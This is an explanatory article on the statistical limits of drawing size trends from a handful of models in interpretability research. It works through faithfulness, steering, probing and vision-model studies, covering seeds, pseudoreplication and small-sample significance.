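# Drawing conclusions about model size and training from a handful of models in interpretability research

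## What is a claim about model size in interpretability research?

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network arrives at its outputs. They look for the internal parts that produce a behaviour, the information that internal signals carry, and signs that the reasoning a model writes out matches the process behind its answer. Most of them now work on language models, which developers tend to release in several sizes. Papers therefore often measure something in models of different sizes, commonly three to six of them, and report how it changes with model size.

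A *size trend* is a claim that some score rises, falls or changes abruptly as a model's number of parameters grows. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) compared the versions of Llama-2, an older model from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They had each version answer yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset while writing out its reasoning, then edited the questions so that the right answer changed. If a model reached the new right answer but its new reasoning did not mention the edit, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. The unfaithfulness score was 7.81 for the 7B model, 4.38 for 13B and 3.81 for 70B. The size trend here is that larger models give more faithful explanations.

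The same experiment produced three other scores, and they don't line up so well.

| Llama-2 version | Unfaithful after an edit (lower is better) | Answer flips when the reasoning is paraphrased (lower is better) | Answer flips when a mistake is inserted (higher is better) | Usefulness of the reasoning to a student model (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.81 | 3.79 | 70.62 | 15.97 |
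| 13B | 4.38 | 4.1 | 69.62 | 6.16 |
| 70B | 3.81 | 1.2 | 61.24 | 16.97 |

The mistake test is also meant to measure faithfulness, since a model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer when that reasoning contains a mistake. The larger models do worse on this test. On the remaining two measures, the 13B model comes last. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the 70B model generally did best and remarked that the 13B model was surprisingly weak.

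The paper's method samples several candidate explanations and picks one. In another experiment, raising the number of candidates from 10 to 50 increased the 70B model's unfaithfulness score from 3.81 to 6.49, an increase almost five times as large as the gap between the 13B and 70B models. The 70B model also ran in a compressed form, with 4 bits per parameter, because the full model left too little memory on the four graphics cards. If the two smaller models ran uncompressed, compression changed along with size. The trend may still be real, but three data points are little evidence of why the models fall in that order.

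### What interpretability researchers measure

An *interpretability score* here means any number meant to measure how well people can read, locate or influence a model's internal workings or stated reasoning. Most of these scores come from four kinds of work.

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find one, researchers typically replace the internal signals of one component with signals from a different input and see whether the behaviour changes. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, list "faithfulness" among the usual scores for a circuit, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the whole network does. (The word has a different meaning for written reasoning, which causes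 some confusion.)

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along while it processes text. Researchers usually measure the probe's accuracy. A probe can be accurate on a property that the model never uses, because it picks up correlations. One of the better-known size trends comes from probing. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported evidence that linear representations of truth, which a probe can read off along a single direction, "emerge with scale".

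*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, for instance to make it refuse more often. The score is how much the behaviour changes, sometimes with a penalty for side effects.

The last kind concerns *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Yeo and colleagues separate plausibility (a human finds the explanation convincing) from faithfulness (the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its decision). Measuring faithfulness their way requires no access to the model's internals, so some researchers would not count it as interpretability. It belongs here because it also aims to find out whether something people can read is a good guide to the process that produced an answer. As with the other kinds, the data consist of one score per model for a small number of models.

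Researchers also build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to show a known behaviour, to check whether an interpretability method finds it. Sharkey and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any network the field agrees to study in depth, and they want several copies of each such network with different random seeds.

### What differs when two models differ in size

A network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count depends on whether it includes the embedding layers, which turn words into vectors and back. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a set of models. The smallest has 70 million parameters in total and 19 million outside the embedding layers, while the largest has 12 billion and 11.3 billion. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by the first count and about 600 times by the second,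 so the slope of any size trend depends on which count is used. *Pythia* recommends the second count for most analyses.

The *training pipeline* is everything that produced a model: architecture, data, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces), pretraining recipe and later fine-tuning. A *model family* is a group of models of different sizes that a developer released together and made with nearly the same pipeline. The pipelines within a family can still differ substantially. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers commonly treat the GPT-Neo models as one consistent family, even though they differ in architecture details, code, tokenizer and data.

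Two possible causes are *confounded* when they vary together in a sample, so that their effects can't be separated. The first release of Pythia had a small case of this. The learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) fell to a tenth of its starting value in the models up to 2.8B, but to zero in the 6.9B and 12B models. Any jump between 2.8B and 6.9B could therefore have come from size or from the learning rate. The developers retrained the whole suite to remove this and other inconsistencies, reran their analyses, and found that their results held.

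Two models can also differ when size and recipe are identical, because training starts from random initial weights and goes through the data in a random order. These random choices are together called the *training seed*. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) separate conclusions about an artifact, the one trained model tested, from conclusions about the procedure that made it. A size trend is a conclusion about procedures, so it is supposed to hold for another 13B model trained the same way, as well as for the one available for download.

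*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names to locate a transition early in training. In the released Pythia models, the transition falls at step 2000 for 160M and 410M and at step 1000 for 1B. In a separately trained 160M model with the same architecture and tokenizer, it falls at step 2850. Part of the difference between the two 160M models may come from how often each run saved its state, and the paper does not base its conclusions about size on the extra run. Still, the two models differ by 850 steps, nearly as much as the 1000-step range across the three released sizes.

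### Spread, error and correlation

The *standard deviation* is, roughly, how far values typically lie from their average. The *standard error* is how far an estimate, such as an average, would typically move if someone repeated the study with a fresh sample. For an average of *n* independent measurements, it equals the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so halving the standard error takes four times as many measurements. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With many measurements, it extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

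*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. With only two models, it is always exactly 1 or −1 unless their scores tie. Some size trends rest on just two models at a time. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports that its method for detecting truthfulness from a model's internals is more accurate in the larger model of each family: 78.36 for Gemma-2 9B against 70.33 for the 2B version, and 70.23 for Llama-2-Chat 13B against 65.98 for 7B. The agreement between the two pairs is some evidence of a size trend, but the 13B Llama model scores about the same as the 2B Gemma model, so the differences between the families offset a roughly sixfold difference in size.

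### What the prompts repeat

A results table usually lists models on one side and datasets on the other. Each cell is a *model-dataset pair* and holds an average over hundreds or thousands of prompts, often followed by a ± value. If a cell reports 50% accuracy on 10,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or only half a percentage point. A study of three models on five such datasets makes 150,000 measurements, but its sample size for a question about model size is three.

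A claim's *unit of replication* is the thing that researchers must repeat to test the claim. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, explain it with mice. A researcher who thinks that male mice have heavier brains than female mice could weigh the brains of five males and five females once each, or those of one male and one female five times each. Both designs give ten measurements, but the second cannot show whether the sexes differ, however exact the scales, because it compares only two animals. Biologists use the term *pseudoreplication* for counting such repeat measurements as a larger sample. Lazic and colleagues found it in 46% of the 200 animal studies they examined (another 32% gave too little information to judge). They add that no later analysis can correct for repeating the wrong thing.

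In a study of model size, each trained model is a single subject, and testing it on many prompts is like weighing the same mouse many times. A test set can also contain fewer independent measurements than items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups 195 items in one of its test sets into 75 distinct prompts, because outputs from the same prompt resemble each other and counting all 195 as independent would make the standard error too small.

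*Between-model variation* means the differences in score that remain between models after accounting for size, and that more prompts cannot remove. A little algebra shows why they can't. Take *m* models of the same size and give each of them *n* prompts. Call the standard deviation between models τ and the standard deviation between prompts within a model σ. The standard error of the overall average is then

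√(τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mn*)).

More prompts shrink only the second term. With invented but reasonable figures (τ of 3 percentage points, σ of 50, three models, 10,000 prompts each), the standard error is 1.76 points. Using a hundred times as many prompts lowers it to 1.73, while adding three more models instead lowers it to 1.24.

The benchmark tables for Pythia have the same layout, though they report ordinary test accuracy rather than an interpretability score. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, the 160M model scores 0.365, the 410M model 0.567 and the 1B model 0.365 again, each with a ± of just under 0.05. That ± matches the standard error of a proportion for about a hundred questions, so it appears to cover only the choice of questions. The 12B model scores 0.548, and another 12B model, trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed, scores 0.394. A longer test would narrow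 the ± but would not show what a second 410M model would score.

### Four different claims

Papers on interpretability and size tend to slide between claims that need quite different evidence.

One kind of claim is that something exists in a particular model. For example, Llama-2 7B sometimes reaches a correct answer with reasoning that ignores the decisive edit. One model is enough to support a claim like this, and testing more prompts strengthens the evidence. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) observes that most tests of language models so far have this form, showing that there is a model that does a particular thing.

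*It differs between these models.* Llama-2 7B has a higher unfaithfulness score on StrategyQA than Llama-2 70B. Here too, the right test is to repeat the measurement across prompts, because the claim is about these two models on one kind of question and holds whatever the reason for the difference.

The claim *it changes with size* covers unmeasured models at intermediate and larger sizes, and in new training runs. Its unit of replication is the trained model. Additional models provide less evidence if they are not independent of one another, and the same 2024 framework paper points out that they often aren't, because developers train on similar web data and sometimes on text written by other models.

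*A training method causes it.* A researcher might claim that a certain kind of fine-tuning makes written reasoning more faithful. The unit is again the trained model, but the researcher also has to apply the method separately to several models and leave comparable ones without it. Lazic and colleagues discuss a close parallel, the idea that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice. Comparing one strain of each cannot test this, even with hundreds of animals per strain, because any two strains may differ in intelligence for unrelated reasons. Comparing one model family with the fine-tuning to one without it has the same problem. Some papers acknowledge this limitation. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) had the computing budget for only one training run per condition. It calls its comparisons descriptive and asks for at least five seeds before anyone draws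 firm conclusions.

Safety work relies on claims about model size and training methods. According to Sharkey and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability, which studies models' internal mechanisms, typically uses models smaller than those at the frontier. They warn that focusing on small models may reward methods that fail in the settings where safety matters most. A deception probe that works on a 7B model is useful for a far larger one only if something like a size trend holds, or at least if nothing important breaks as models get larger. A developer who picks a training method because it seems to keep written reasoning honest is relying on the causal claim that the method has this effect.

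The evidence for such extrapolation is thin. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) noted that far less work existed on how internal representations change with scale than on how performance does. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found that the smaller of its 1.5B to 7B models separated true and false statements less clearly. It suggested that the representation may become clearer with scale, but cautioned that its findings may not carry over to frontier models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fitted curves to small models across three orders of magnitude of computing power and extrapolated them to an 8B model. The curves predicted that model's loss (its error at predicting text) to within 0.11 nats. For the interpretability scores, the paper claims only that the extrapolation bounds them within their natural ranges,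 which is a much weaker test.

### Why the samples are small

Few model families come in many sizes. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues surveyed the commonly used ones and counted four models for GPT-2, five each for T5 and BLOOM, and nine for OPT, whose training data is not public. They built Pythia to fill this gap. It has eight sizes from 70M to 12B parameters, all trained on the same public data in the same order, with 154 saved checkpoints per model. They also trained a second set of eight on the same data with duplicates removed. In 2026, researchers still use Pythia to make claims about model size.

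The Pythia suite has one copy of each model size per dataset. The developers considered training more, but 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million US dollars in computing, and they judged that one copy of each model was the best use of their budget. Training one copy of all eight sizes took 136,070 hours of A100 GPU time, including 72,300 for the 12B model and 510 for the 70M model. One more copy of the largest model therefore takes about as much computing time as 140 more copies of the smallest. Training multiple copies is affordable for small models, and later multi-seed suites have mostly done it at those sizes, but it is very expensive at the sizes safety researchers most want to know about.

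## How much can three to nine models show?

Suppose a researcher measures an interpretability score in three models of different sizes, and size has no effect on the score. The scores will still vary because no two models behave identically. Barring ties, they can fall in six orders, all equally likely. Two of these, steadily up and steadily down, look like a size trend, so a clean trend will appear one time in three.

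A set of *n* scores can fall in *n*! orders, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. The probability of a perfect order is therefore 2/*n*!, which shrinks quickly with each extra model.

| Number of models | Probability of a perfect order by chance | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 1/60 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 1/360 | 0.811 |
| 9 | 1/181,440 | 0.666 |

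A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If only the order of the scores counts, three or four models are too few to reach significance, and five reach it only when they fall in perfect order. A researcher who committed to a direction beforehand can halve the p-value, which makes the smallest possible value low enough for four models (1/24) but not for three (1/6).

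Repeating the comparison in other model families helps a lot. If size has no effect, the chance that the result rises steadily with size in two families of three models each, or falls steadily in both, is 1/18. For three families it is 1/108. These figures assume that the families are independent, but models trained on similar web data are not entirely independent.

The order ignores how far apart the scores are. The correlation between score and size takes these distances into account, and the last column of the table gives the threshold it has to exceed. The thresholds come from the formula *t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²), which turns a correlation *r* into a number with a known distribution under chance. With three models, the threshold is so high that the points must look as if they lie exactly on a line. Even a correlation of 0.95 has a p-value of about 0.2.

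### How steep is the trend?

A significance test only addresses whether there is a trend. Someone who wants to know whether a probe will still work on a larger model needs the slope as well. The usual approach fits a straight line to the score against the logarithm of size:

score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(size) + error.

Here *b* is the change in score for each tenfold increase in parameters. The error term includes the between-model variation, with standard deviation τ. If prompt noise is small enough to ignore, the standard error of the slope is

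τ / √Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²,

where the *xᵢ* are the logarithms of the model sizes and *x̄* is their average. Widely spaced sizes make the denominator larger and the estimate more precise.

For models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the base-10 logarithms are 0.845, 1.114 and 1.845. Their squared distances from the average add up to 0.536, and the square root of that is 0.732. If τ is 5 percentage points, the standard error is 5 / 0.732, or 6.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

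The width of the confidence interval then depends on where the figure for τ came from. If the researcher knows it from elsewhere, such as from repeated training runs, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 13 points. A real improvement of 10 points between 7B and 70B would fail to reach significance roughly seven times in ten.

Usually nobody has measured τ, so the researcher has to estimate it from the same three points. A line has two adjustable numbers, so three points leave only one piece of information about the scatter around it. This makes the estimate so unreliable that in 38% of cases it is less than half the true value. The correct interval allows for this by using 12.7 standard errors instead of 1.96, which gives about ±87 points and rules out almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 100.

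The 13B model adds little because it is close to the 7B model on a logarithmic scale. Dropping it would only raise the standard error from 6.8 to 7.1 points. With the same τ, the eight sizes of the Pythia suite, from 70M to 12B, would give a standard error of 2.4 points. The 95% interval would be about ±6 points even if the researcher estimated τ from those eight models.

Three models can still be enough to detect a large effect. If repeated training runs show that τ is 1 point, the interval for the three Llama sizes shrinks to ±2.7 points, and a 15-point difference would be convincing. But most of the evidence for that conclusion would come from the repeated runs.

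### Lines, thresholds and U-shapes

Some claims about model size describe the shape of a trend, such as an ability that appears abruptly above a certain size, but results from three models can fit several shapes. For example, invented scores of 60 for a 7B model, 61 for 13B and 70 for 70B all lie within about a point of a straight line on a logarithmic scale of model size. A threshold anywhere between 13B and 70B fits equally well, with scores near 60 below it and 70 above it. A U-shaped parabola passes through all three points exactly, with its lowest point just under 6B, so all three models are on the same side of the U.

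These curves give very different values for untested models. At 30B, the line gives 66, while the threshold curve gives either about 60 or about 70, depending on where the jump is. At 1B, the line gives 50 and the parabola gives 65.

Testing on more prompts cannot show which of these curves is right, because even perfectly measured scores at three sizes would be consistent with all of them. A curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through three points, so a close fit does not show that the curve has the right shape. A fourth model can reveal that the shape is wrong. To distinguish a jump from a steep but smooth rise, a researcher needs several models near the supposed threshold and an estimate of how much models of the same size differ.

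### Steering in three Llama 2 models

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a scaling law for steering based on a three-point curve of this kind, using the chat versions of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. The method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of answers to the same question. One pair consists of a refusal and a set of tips in response to a request for help with stealing money. At every layer, the researchers subtracted the activations for the non-refusing answer from those for the refusal, then averaged the differences over all pairs. This gave one steering vector per layer that points towards refusal.

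They then added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded how much the model's tendency to choose the refusing answer changed. The largest change is the "peak effectiveness". They reported that it falls as models grow, and fitted the curve

*y* = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42*x*),

where *y* is peak effectiveness and *x* is the number of parameters, apparently in billions.

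The curve has three adjustable numbers and the study has three models, so a good fit was guaranteed for any three values that fall at a slowing rate. The curve gives an effectiveness of about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. Nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B, where size less than doubles. From 13B to 70B, size increases more than fivefold, but effectiveness drops by only about 0.01. The claim that larger models are harder to steer therefore depends almost entirely on the 7B model being easier to steer than the other two.

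The curve quickly stops making sense outside the measured range. For a 1B model, it gives a *y* of 1.66, but *y* cannot be larger than 1 if it is a change in the probability of refusing, as the paper's description suggests.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. That may be right, but if size had no effect, three scores would still fall in this order one time in six, and in this order or its reverse one time in three. They also found that the best layers for adding and for subtracting the vector were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in 13B and identical in 70B. They took this as possible evidence about how large models store features, but this trend is also just an ordering of three small numbers.

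Their finding that pushing away from refusal worked better than pushing towards it is better supported, because it held in all three models. For these models on this dataset, the finding does not depend on size. They warn that the results may differ for other topics and ask for tests on other behaviours and architectures.

To judge whether size affects steerability, we also need to know how much steerability varies between models of the same size. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested four chat models of similar size (7 to 8 billion parameters) from Llama, Mistral and Qwen. For each of seven behaviours, including refusal, Raj looked for the setting that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general benchmarks by more than a fixed amount. The usable range depended on the model, the behaviour and the layer. Models of similar size can therefore differ in how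 far they can be steered, and a difference between one 7B model and one 13B model partly reflects this variation.

Other work on steering does not point to a simple decline either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites an experiment by Soo and colleagues in which steering effectiveness varied non-linearly with model size, and another study which found that larger models are not necessarily more steerable. The first result is hard to reconcile with a single smooth curve, though the second is compatible with a decline.

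### Several scores from the same three models

Papers often report several scores for each model, which makes it more likely that at least one will show a trend by chance. With three models and four independent scores, the probability that at least one score consistently rises or falls across the models by chance is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%. With five models, it is under 7%.

Yeo and colleagues, for example, reported four explanation scores for Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. Two of them fall steadily as model size increases: unfaithfulness after an edited question, and the share of answers that flip after an inserted mistake. This is an unremarkable result. If the four scores were independent and unrelated to size, two or more would rise or fall steadily with size 33 times in 81, or about 41% of the time. The scores are not independent, since the same models produced them on the same dataset, but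 even in the extreme case in which all four always moved together, the figure would be a third.

The two tests also show opposite trends in faithfulness. A paper that reported only one of them would have shown a clean trend, but its direction would have depended on which test was used.

Lines fitted to the two scores establish little because each has only three points. The unfaithfulness score has a correlation of −0.79 with the logarithm of size and a p-value of about 0.4. The mistake score has a correlation of −0.99, but its p-value is still about 0.1. If the high correlation counts as evidence, the mistake score has the better-supported trend, in which larger models become less faithful.

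Yeo and colleagues also ran the 70B model with different rules for choosing among its candidate explanations. Their comparison between sizes uses a rule that combines two criteria: whether the model judges that the explanation follows from the question and answer, and how many key words they share. Under that rule, 61.24% of the 70B model's answers flipped after a mistake. With word overlap alone, 70.83% did, slightly more than the 7B model's 70.62% under the combined rule. Unfaithfulness after an edit rose to 6.6 when the rule took the most probable explanation, similar to the rise with 50 candidates instead of 10. An ordinary choice of method can therefore move one model's result by more than the difference between two sizes. This does not show that the trends are false, because the smaller models might have shifted in the same way under other rules. The paper also reports that the 7B model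 with the combined rule gives more interpretable reasoning than the 70B model with the other prompting methods tried.

### When no trend appears

A small study can also conclude too quickly that size makes no difference. The best-known negative result comes from image recognition, where Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. One reason to expect an improvement was that a larger network has more units (individual neurons or channels), so it might not need to use one unit for several unrelated features.

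For each unit, human participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images would activate it more. The interpretability score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%. The experiment covered about 84 randomly chosen units per network (767 in all). Over 1,900 participants gave more than 130,000 responses, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

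All nine networks scored around 80% when the example images were photographs. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, although the networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. The newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped people less, and scores with these images seemed to decline as classification accuracy rose. The researchers concluded that scale does not improve interpretability of this kind.

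Although there are a great many responses, the sample for a claim about scale is nine networks. If the correlation between size and score in such a sample is zero, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about −0.66 to 0.66. (The interval is calculated for ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models, and its ends are then converted back to correlations.) A true correlation of 0.66 would mean that size accounts for 44% of the variation in score between models. With six models the interval is ±0.81, and with four it is ±0.96.

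The result is still informative about the size of the effect, which a correlation does not measure. If all the models score within a few points of each other, model size cannot be making a large difference within the range tested, whatever the correlation. Suppose nine models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 6.8 to 89 million parameters and scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the observed slope is zero, its 95% confidence interval is about ±4.4 points per tenfold increase in size. The data could therefore be consistent with a fairly strong correlation and still rule out an effect of 10 points.

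*Equivalence testing* formalizes this. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. One test then checks whether the data exclude effects at or above the upper margin, and a second checks whether they exclude effects at or below the lower margin. If both exclude them at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. An ordinary non-significant result does not support this conclusion, because a study with too few models will produce one whether or not there is an effect.

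When Zimmermann and colleagues planned their experiment, they wrote that they would consider a difference of at least 10 percentage points between two models practically relevant. With that as the margin, the illustration with nine models would pass easily, because its 90% interval is about ±3.5 points. Three models of 7B, 13B and 70B with a τ of 5 points would not pass. Even if the observed slope were zero, the 90% interval would be ±11 points if τ were known and ±43 points if τ were estimated from the three scores.

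They used the 10-point figure to calculate how many units they needed per network. Assuming that units within a network vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, they arrived at 86, but used 84 for practical reasons. This is the right calculation for comparing two particular networks, but it doesn't show how many networks are needed for a conclusion about scale.

An equivalence test also applies only to the range of sizes in the sample, and here the largest model is 13 times the size of the smallest. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as the largest one tested, and its weights were not public. The paper nevertheless argues that larger models are unlikely to change the result much. Later work with automated scores has found differences that nine networks were too few to confirm or rule out. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at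 Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored 835 vision models and found that the more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used different automated measures and found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower.

A narrow spread between networks is also only as reliable as the score used to measure it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the image-choosing task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with nearly uninformative ones. People should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, probably because the weakly activating images let them rule out the wrong answer.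 ResNet-50 led by 83% to 80% in the original study, but subtracting these baselines puts the transformer ahead by 3 or 4 points. The correction is small compared with a 10-point margin but as large as many of the differences between the networks.

### Six vision models and a choice between breadth and depth

Colin and colleagues then used a different method to compare six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are about the size of ViT-B and are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for general use. The researchers examined features rather than single neurons. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many components, each ideally standing for one concept. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then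 either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described it in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The median score on the clicking task was 86 for ViT-B and 80.3 for ViT-S. Among the foundation models, CLIP scored 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. The paper concludes that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised model of the same size, with p < 0.001 for each comparison with ViT-B.

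Those p-values come from variation between features and responses, so they support a claim about these particular models. Testing whether foundation-style training makes features harder to interpret requires comparing many trained models, and there are only two supervised models and four foundation models here. If the type of training made no difference, the two supervised models would still take the top two places out of six one time in 15. They also take the top two places on both scores for written descriptions, but the three scores correlate at 0.8 or higher across the six models, so they are far from three independent confirmations. ViT-S is less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3, and the gap between the two supervised models (5.7 points) is almost as large as the gap between ViT-B and CLIP.

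The title's claim that capability and interpretability are different things relies on null results. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any interpretability score and performance on three visual tasks, and they describe the two as largely unrelated. But for image classification and segmentation (dividing an image into its parts), all six correlations were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. With six models, a correlation of −0.77 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.97 to 0.11, which is compatible both with no relationship and with a strong tendency for more capable models to be less interpretable. Colin and colleagues also rescore the clicks by a second method and describe the new ranking as "highly correlated" with the original, with a correlation of 0.71 (p = 0.11), so by their own standard −0.77 is a strong correlation.

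The paper does find that models whose features respond to small, well-defined areas of an image score higher on interpretability, with correlations of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82 for the three scores. These are high enough to take seriously even with six models. But 0.99 and 0.91 are the two highest of 27 correlations (nine properties of the models times three scores), and the p-value below 0.001 for the correlation of 0.99 is too low. Six scores have 720 possible orders, so even a perfect match between two rankings has a p-value of 2/720, or about 0.003. According to the limitations section, six architectures give little statistical power and cannot separate properties that vary together, and almost all the models are the same size. The study therefore leaves the effect of size open.

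To plan the experiment, Colin and colleagues ran a pilot to decide whether to use a fixed number of human judgements to measure more units of a model or to measure each unit more thoroughly. They collected full data on 80 neurons of DINOv2, which gave an average score of 0.5555, and then repeatedly drew smaller samples from these data to see how much the average moved. It typically moved by 0.014 when they kept all the data for 30 neurons, and by 0.028 when they kept all 80 neurons but only one image and three trials for each. They decided to cover as many features as possible, and the main experiment included between 545 and 1,305 per model.

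Sampling more neurons makes the average more representative of the model, whereas running more trials improves the estimates for the neurons already sampled. The same reasoning favours more models over more prompts. The pilot probably makes the larger samples look slightly more accurate than they are. With 60 neurons the average moved by only 0.006, but those 60 were three quarters of the 80 used to define the right answer. The published figures imply a standard deviation between neurons of about 0.1, so 60 neurons drawn from the whole model would give a standard error of about 0.013.

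If features vary about as much as those neurons, measuring 1,000 features per model reduces the standard error of a model's average to roughly 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. The highest and lowest of the six models are 15 points apart on the clicking task. Measuring more features would therefore hardly improve the comparison between supervised and foundation models, but adding a second, separately trained supervised ViT-B would.

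## Would retraining the model or rerunning the method change the result?

A second ViT-B trained from different random weights would be a different network, so it would probably score differently from the first. Colin and colleagues would also have to train a new sparse autoencoder to extract its features, and a new autoencoder might find somewhat different features even in the first network.

Every point in a plot of score against model size carries both kinds of noise. As before, τ is the standard deviation between models, here between training runs of the same model. Let ω be the standard deviation between runs of the interpretability method on one fixed model. If a researcher runs the method *k* times on one model and averages the results, the standard deviation of the plotted score is

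√(τ² + ω²/*k*).

Extra runs of the method, like extra prompts, shrink only the second term. Rerunning a method usually takes far less compute than pretraining a model again, so researchers know much more about ω than about τ.

### Ten copies of each model

Some of the best public evidence on τ comes from *PolyPythias* (2025). Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. With the existing models, this makes ten seeds per size and fifty training runs. Each seed changes both the initial weights and how the training documents are shuffled and packed together, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

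Average results were largely stable across seeds. On the four tests where these models beat guessing, models of the same size had similar accuracy, and larger models did better. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and names, also performed similarly across seeds and improved with model size. For scores like these, one training run represents its model size reasonably well, at least up to 410M parameters.

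On four harder tests, including WSC, all five model sizes did about as well as guessing, so the released 410M model's large lead over the 160M model on WSC probably doesn't reflect a real difference in ability. Gender bias scores also varied a lot between seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poorly written tests. Because τ depends on which score is measured, a small τ for accuracy is weak evidence that τ is also small for steering or circuits.

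Copies with similar accuracy can still give different answers to individual questions. To measure this, the researchers used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means two models always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts. The κ between each copy and seed 0 settled at about 0.5. Two models that each spread their answers evenly over four options would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5%.

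This matters for interpretability because researchers often explain particular answers, or study only the prompts that a model answers correctly. A retrained copy of the model would answer a different set of prompts correctly, and it would not give some of the answers they had explained.

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, were outliers. The researchers flagged any run whose accuracy on at least one of the four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This rule can miss outliers, since two equally bad runs out of ten can never both be more than two standard deviations away on the same test. But those two runs were also the only ones with spikes in their training loss.

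Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, so someone who picked one of the ten at random would have had a 20% chance of studying an atypical model. The true rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. In a study whose largest model is 410M, an atypical run would also do the most harm at that size, because the largest model has a strong influence on the slope.

Both outliers were 410M runs, but this is only weak evidence that training becomes less stable as models grow, because two outliers placed at random among the fifty runs would share a size 18% of the time. Further evidence comes from the phases of training, which van der Wal and colleagues identified from statistics of each model's parameters. The first change of phase came at about step 2,000 in the 160M runs, with no measurable spread. At 410M it came at about step 18,000, with a spread of 22,600 steps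 even without the two outliers. However, the outliers helped to define the phases for that size, so part of the spread may be an artefact. Either way, it would be risky to assume that τ measured in small models stays the same in larger ones.

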